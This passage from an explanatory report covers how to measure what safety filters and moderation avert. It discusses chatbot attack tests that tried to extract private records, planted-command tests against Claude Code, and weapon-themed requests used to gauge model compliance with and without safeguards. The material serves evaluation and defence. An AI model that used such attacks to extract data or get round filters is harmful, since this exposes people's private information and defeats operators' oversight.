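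### Turning attack tests into dollars

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) estimated how much three controls would save a company whose chatbot can search private records. They filled the record store with invented names and social security numbers, then ran five kinds of automated attack with and without each control.

They turned the test results into dollars in three steps. First, if s of n attacks succeeded, they estimated the chance of success as

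(s + 1) / (n + 2).

For 0 successes in 50 attempts, this formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives 1/52, or 1.9%, well below the 95% upper bound of 5.8%.

Second, they gave each kind of successful attack a triangular loss distribution, defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For a leak of private data, these were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, based on a report about data breaches. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of these three values, here $185,000. They ran 10,000 simulated trials for each attack, drawing a loss whenever the attack succeeded. With no control, all 50 attempts to extract private data succeeded, so the estimated chance of success is 51/52 and the expected loss is 51/52 × $185,000, or about $181,000, close to the simulated average of $181,223.

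Third, they subtracted the expected loss with each control from the expected loss without it, then divided the difference by the control's cost, which they set at $30,000 for all three.

| Control | Total expected loss | Averted loss | Return per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $313,712 | – | – |
| Access control | $18,966 | $294,746 | 9.83 |
| Redaction of private details | $134,425 | $179,287 | 5.97 |
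| NeMo Guardrails | $312,256 | $1,456 | 0.05 |

The small saving for NeMo Guardrails is random variation in the simulation. In the attack tests, NeMo Guardrails stopped no more attacks of any kind than the system with no control, and it let through five more attacks of one kind. The expected loss, calculated directly, is about $100 higher with it than without it. The tests used only one configuration, and a better one might have stopped more attacks.

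None of the returns subtracts the cost of lost legitimate use. Moulton and colleagues simulated access control by making all the private records unavailable to the chatbot. An employee with a good reason to look something up would get nothing, and deleting the records would have prevented the leaks equally well. Redaction also removes details that a legitimate user might need. If lost use cost the company about $115,000 more under access control than under redaction, access control would lose its lead.

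When the calculation leaves out the cost of lost use, access control has a higher return than redaction only if it costs less than about 1.6 times as much. Nearly all of redaction's saving comes from private data, so halving the assumed cost of a leak would cut redaction's return from 5.97 to about 3.

The largest gap is how often attacks happen. The $313,712 is the expected loss from one attack of each kind, but the $30,000 is an annual cost, so dividing one by the other assumes that each attack happens once a year. If all five happened ten times a year, every return would be ten times as high. Access control would break even if the full set of five happened about once every ten years, and redaction if it happened about once every six. If attackers tried only to extract private data, the two controls would do equally well, since both stopped all 50 attempts.

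### What a simulated saving can't establish

No company lost money in either study. Chen's database was real, but the dollar value of each deletion was an assumption, and the records in the attack tests were invented. The simulations can help identify which prices would change a decision. They can't show that an operator would have lost $302 per case or $313,712 per set of attacks without the filter, since other controls might have prevented part of the loss.

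A saving can also come from something other than the filter. In Chen's database test, DeepSeek-V3.1 caused an average loss of $1,350 on one task with no gate and $540 with a gate whose budget was 6,500. That budget was large enough to allow the deletion, but the model proposed it in only two of five runs. Subtracting the two averages would credit the gate with an $810 saving that came from the model proposing fewer deletions.

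## What operators of deployed services can count

A simulation can assign a value to every event, but the operator of a live service is limited to the data it collects. The operator usually knows how many outputs its filter withheld, how many users appealed successfully, and which incidents were discovered. It may also have reviewers check a sample of released traffic. Social media companies have published such figures for years, so their reports are the best guide to what each figure can show.

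### Why a block count rises

Suppose Filter A from the running example handles 10,000 outputs a month, 500 of them harmful, and blocks 1,000. The next month it blocks 1,080. The table lists three possible reasons for the increase. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that were harmful.

| What changed | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Harmful released | Precision | Released-harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
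| Nothing (first month) | 400 | 600 | 100 | 40% | 1.1% |
| The filter recognizes more harm | 480 | 600 | 20 | 44% | 0.2% |
| The filter blocks more harmless outputs | 400 | 680 | 100 | 37% | 1.1% |
| Users send 100 more harmful requests | 480 | 600 | 120 | 44% | 1.3% |

The last three rows have the same block count, but escaped harm falls by four fifths in one, stays level in another and rises by a fifth in the third. Operators can't tell from precision whether the filter improved or attacks increased. They can tell from the released-harm rate, but the extra wrongful blocks barely change that rate, so they need both measures.

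Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reports that in late 2024 Meta's enforcement actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, and Davy infers that at least some of the increase in enforcement was unjustified. The number of mistakes probably did rise, but the rate may hardly have changed, because successful appeals grew by about the same proportion as enforcement actions. Appeals can't settle the question, since many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

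Meta published its first direct estimate of precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), although Davy says that it publishes none. The estimate comes too late to explain the peak in 2024. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake by Meta's own rules. The 2025 report also puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes among the hundreds of billions of posts each quarter.

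A low block count is just as ambiguous, because the filter may be broken. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that 67 checks in a live agent system had been executing empty strings for months, so they checked nothing and raised no alarm. To rule this out for six newer detectors, the researchers switched off each one in turn and confirmed that a known fault then got through. However, the six detectors together caught none of four new kinds of fault.

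### What users still saw

Facebook used to highlight its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech, this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%. But as Facebook (2021) conceded, the rate doesn't show what the company is missing. If software finds 97 posts and users report 3, the rate is 97%, no matter how many other posts nobody found.

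The company therefore treats prevalence as its most important measure. Meta defines it as the share of all content views in which people saw something that broke its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) writes the same quantity for a single day as

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the number of times people saw item j and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. This is the released-harm rate with each item counted once per view. Suppose Filter A's 900 released outputs were posts, each seen 100 times. Prevalence would be 1.11%. If one of the 10 harmful posts went viral and got 10,000 views instead, prevalence would be 10.9%, with no change in the number of posts blocked or missed.

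Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having reviewers label the posts that appeared in them. A second reviewer may check a label, and a third settles any disagreement. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, which narrows the margin of error. When a violation is so rare that the sample contains too few cases, Meta reports only an upper limit. The measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views and excludes private messages.

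YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of video views that went to videos breaking its rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos. The rate leaves out spam and livestreams, and its 95% interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports that YouTube's rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. YouTube's rate covers nearly all its rules, while each of Meta's rates covers one policy, so the similar figures don't show that the two services are equally safe.

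Counts of removals are much larger and much harder to interpret. Google says it removed more than 20.7 million YouTube videos in the second half of 2025. Its breakdown for the last quarter of 2024 shows how much harm such a count can leave out. Google removed 9,456,987 videos that quarter, about 55% of them before anyone had watched them. But 1.27%, or about 120,000 videos, already had more than 10,000 views each, for a total of at least 1.2 billion views before removal. Google removed another 54 million videos by closing the channels that had posted them, so a supplier could truthfully have reported 64 million removals instead.

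Prevalence includes views of harmful content from before it was removed. Facebook (2019) lists four reasons why people see such content: the company detects it too late, takes time to review it, reviews it and wrongly leaves it up, or never finds it. In the first two cases the content is eventually removed, so they count as successes if the operator counts only removals.

Prevalence still measures escaped harm, not averted loss. Nobody knows how many people would have watched the videos that Google removed before their first view. An outsider also cannot combine the published figures into a miss rate, because removals and precision are based on posts, while prevalence is based on views.

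### Why prevalence changes

Meta's figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook show that it can be hard to credit a filter with a change in prevalence. The figures for late 2024 and early 2025 come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and the later ones come from Meta's own reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
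|---|---:|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewers' training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured rate tripled in a year and a half. If Meta's explanations are right, a large part of the increase came from reviewers labelling the samples differently, so people may not have seen much more violence.

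Changing the rules also changes the violative view rate. The rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. More worryingly, the rate may fall if YouTube simply judges fewer videos to be in violation, as the NZ Herald pointed out in 2021. The Herald also noted that no independent auditor checked the data.

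Meta credits its fall in nudity to language models that it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026 it had announced that AI tools would also help to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring. If similar models do both jobs, they may share blind spots, and the prevalence figure would then leave out content that the filter misses. *Measuring the Prevalence* recommends continually checking labels from such models against human judgment, because the labels can drift when the model, the content or the policy changes.

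The closest thing to an on/off experiment on these platforms began in January 2025, when Meta relaxed its moderation. Meta says it halved its mistakes and that the prevalence of most kinds of violation hardly changed. But The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found a steep rise in violent threats when it analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, from the six months before and after the change. Meta has told its critics that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025 (Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*).

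Both claims could be true. Threats against 100 politicians could multiply without visibly changing a rate calculated over all views on Facebook. Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to permit some posts it used to remove, so a stable rate under the new rules could coincide with an increase in posts that the old rules prohibited. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of moderation from the effect of a tense political year. Meta could have learned much more by first relaxing the rules for a random sample of users.

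### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this reporting compulsory. Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires providers to report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. Providers that use automated moderation must also describe the system and its purposes and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

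The article leaves "accuracy" undefined. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that the literal meaning, correct decisions divided by all decisions, is unsuitable when violations are rare. In the running example, release-all is correct on 950 of 1,000 outputs, so its accuracy is 95%. Filter A's is 93%, so an operator who wanted the best accuracy would switch the filter off. Wei and colleagues add that the law doesn't specify which cases to test or who decides the right answer.

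Davy is harsher and calls the indicators published so far essentially meaningless. He wants companies to report precision, recall and prevalence. His strongest argument is that companies can observe everything on their platforms, so they can sample posts and judge them directly. He also points out that the Act's list of measures closely resembles what companies were already publishing voluntarily. He suggests asking the largest platforms to include the missing figures in the annual risk assessments that the Act requires of them.

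Mandatory figures can also give false confidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws on automated driving, argues that operational data support a claim about a system only if somebody designed the measurement for that claim. A count of decisions reversed after complaints was designed to show how a company handles complaints, and it is weak evidence of how many harmful posts got through.

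### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have no shared measure like prevalence. The next table sorts some of Anthropic's figures from earlier sections by what they disclose.

| Figure | Averted loss | Escaped harm | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: a denial in about 10% of one customer's sessions | No | No | No |
| Claude Code: 937 of 1,053 planted commands blocked | In a test | In a test | No |
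| *Constitutional Classifiers++*: attackers' answers compared with an unprotected model's | In a test | In a test | No |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*: refusals of real traffic | No | No | An upper limit |
| Fable 5: diverted biology queries cut by about 85% | No | No | Probably fewer |

Only the tests provide evidence about harm averted or missed. The figure from real traffic is an upper limit on wrongful blocks because it includes every block, whether correct or not.

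*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research group FAR.AI (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), argues that developers should report test results both before and after adding safeguards. Readers need both to tell whether the safeguards work or the model looks safe merely because it isn't capable of much. The earlier results also show how bad things would get if the safeguards failed.

In a survey of models that newer ones have since replaced, only OpenAI's report on o1 covered both a version that rarely refused and one with safeguards. Anthropic reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but not on the versions with safeguards. Google reported on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, but not on a version that rarely refused. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

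Bowen and colleagues also tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured capability with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a filter. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless versions correctly, so a capability test alone would have made them look equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests, and o1 with less than 15%.

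The two percentages measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other to get averted loss. Even a proper before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of all the safeguards, including the model's training to refuse, and it wouldn't count harmless requests that were refused. A buyer who wants to know what the filter contributes still needs the on/off experiment described earlier.

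*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) found that a combined result can be misleading for biology assistants. Two systems built on Anthropic's Opus, each with its own added controller, passed a test of whether they treated harmful and harmless requests differently. When the researchers separated the contributions, the provider's own behaviour accounted for 55.3 percentage points of this selectivity, while the two controllers contributed −4.3 and 0.0. In a follow-up on new tasks, the systems also placed a heavy burden on harmless requests, with upper confidence bounds of 51.8% and 40.9% against the researchers' limit of 20%. The researchers recommend evaluating the whole route by which users reach a model, and caution that the results don't carry over to filters in commercial production.

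AI developers could in principle sample released answers as Meta samples views. But *CorrectGuard* (2026) points out that major AI platforms let customers forbid the storage of conversations or their review by staff. It proposes training separate models to estimate whether a filter's verdict was correct, without anyone reading the conversation. These models helped identify errors, but how well they worked depended strongly on the filter and on how far the new data differed from the training data. For private traffic, the operator may have to accept a rough estimate of escaped harm.

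### Learning about the outputs that were withheld

Nothing so far solves the selective-labels problem from the bail example, because the operator sees an output's consequences only if it releases the output. The cheapest remedy is an audit in which reviewers grade a random sample of withheld outputs and a sample of released ones.

Suppose Filter A withholds 100 of every 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 40% of the withheld outputs and 1.11% of the released ones are harmful. Per 1,000 outputs, the filter withholds 40 harmful ones and releases 10, so its miss rate is 10/50, or 20%. Calculating this rate requires auditing both withheld and released outputs. The estimate is fairly rough, because reviewers who sampled 1,000 outputs from each group would find only about 11 harmful ones among those released. The true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%. Grading more released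 outputs would narrow that range far more than grading more withheld ones.

In an audit, graders judge what an output would have done. An operator can instead observe the effect by releasing a small random share of the outputs that the filter would withhold. For example, a payment company can approve a few of the payments its fraud filter would decline and see which ones the cardholders dispute.

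If output i has probability pᵢ of this random release, the operator divides any loss it causes by pᵢ. The estimate of averted loss is then

Σ hᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the randomly released outputs.

On average, this equals the loss that all the withheld outputs would have caused, provided each had some chance of release. An operator can give riskier outputs a smaller chance of release, but learns nothing about any group whose chance is zero.

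At a million outputs a month, Filter A withholds 100,000. Releasing a random 1% of those would let out about 400 harmful outputs and 600 harmless ones, for a net loss of 3,400 units, or 1% of the filter's monthly benefit. From this sample, the operator could estimate the harmful share of withheld outputs to within about 3 percentage points. However, if every attempt had a fresh 1% chance of release, an attacker who sent the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one output released. The operator should therefore make the random choice once per user or per request, and apply the same result to repeated attempts.

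Releasing blocked outputs at random is unacceptable where a single output could do severe or irreversible damage, such as help with a biological weapon, child sexual abuse material, or a command that deletes data with no backup. A small expected harm doesn't justify the release when the people who would suffer it never agreed to the experiment. The operator would probably learn little from the sample anyway, because it would rarely include one of these outputs unless they were common. For a chatbot, random release is seldom worth the risk even at lower stakes, because the operator usually can't observe what a reader does with an answer, and a grader can read the blocked text without releasing it.

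In shadow mode, the operator runs a new filter on live traffic and logs its decisions without enforcing them, so no outputs have to be chosen at random for release. If no other filter is running, every output the new filter would have withheld still reaches its recipient, which is as unacceptable for severe harms as random release. It is safer to leave the existing filter on and test the new one on the outputs it lets through.

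If Filter A stayed on and Filter B ran in shadow mode behind it, Filter B would receive only the 900 outputs that Filter A releases. It would flag 8 to 10 of the 10 harmful ones and between 492 and 552 of the harmless ones. Under the example's weights, adding Filter B would avert at most 100 units of harm and lose at least 492 by blocking harmless outputs. The operator would therefore have good reason not to add it, but couldn't tell from the log how it would do as a replacement, because Filter B never receives the outputs that Filter A blocks. Like the replayed logs, this log also doesn't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

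A verdict in shadow mode counts as a release, regardless of its label in the log. *CAVA* (2026) proposes a format for recording agents' actions in which each record includes the depth of enforcement, so that nobody can present a filter that only observed as one that blocked.
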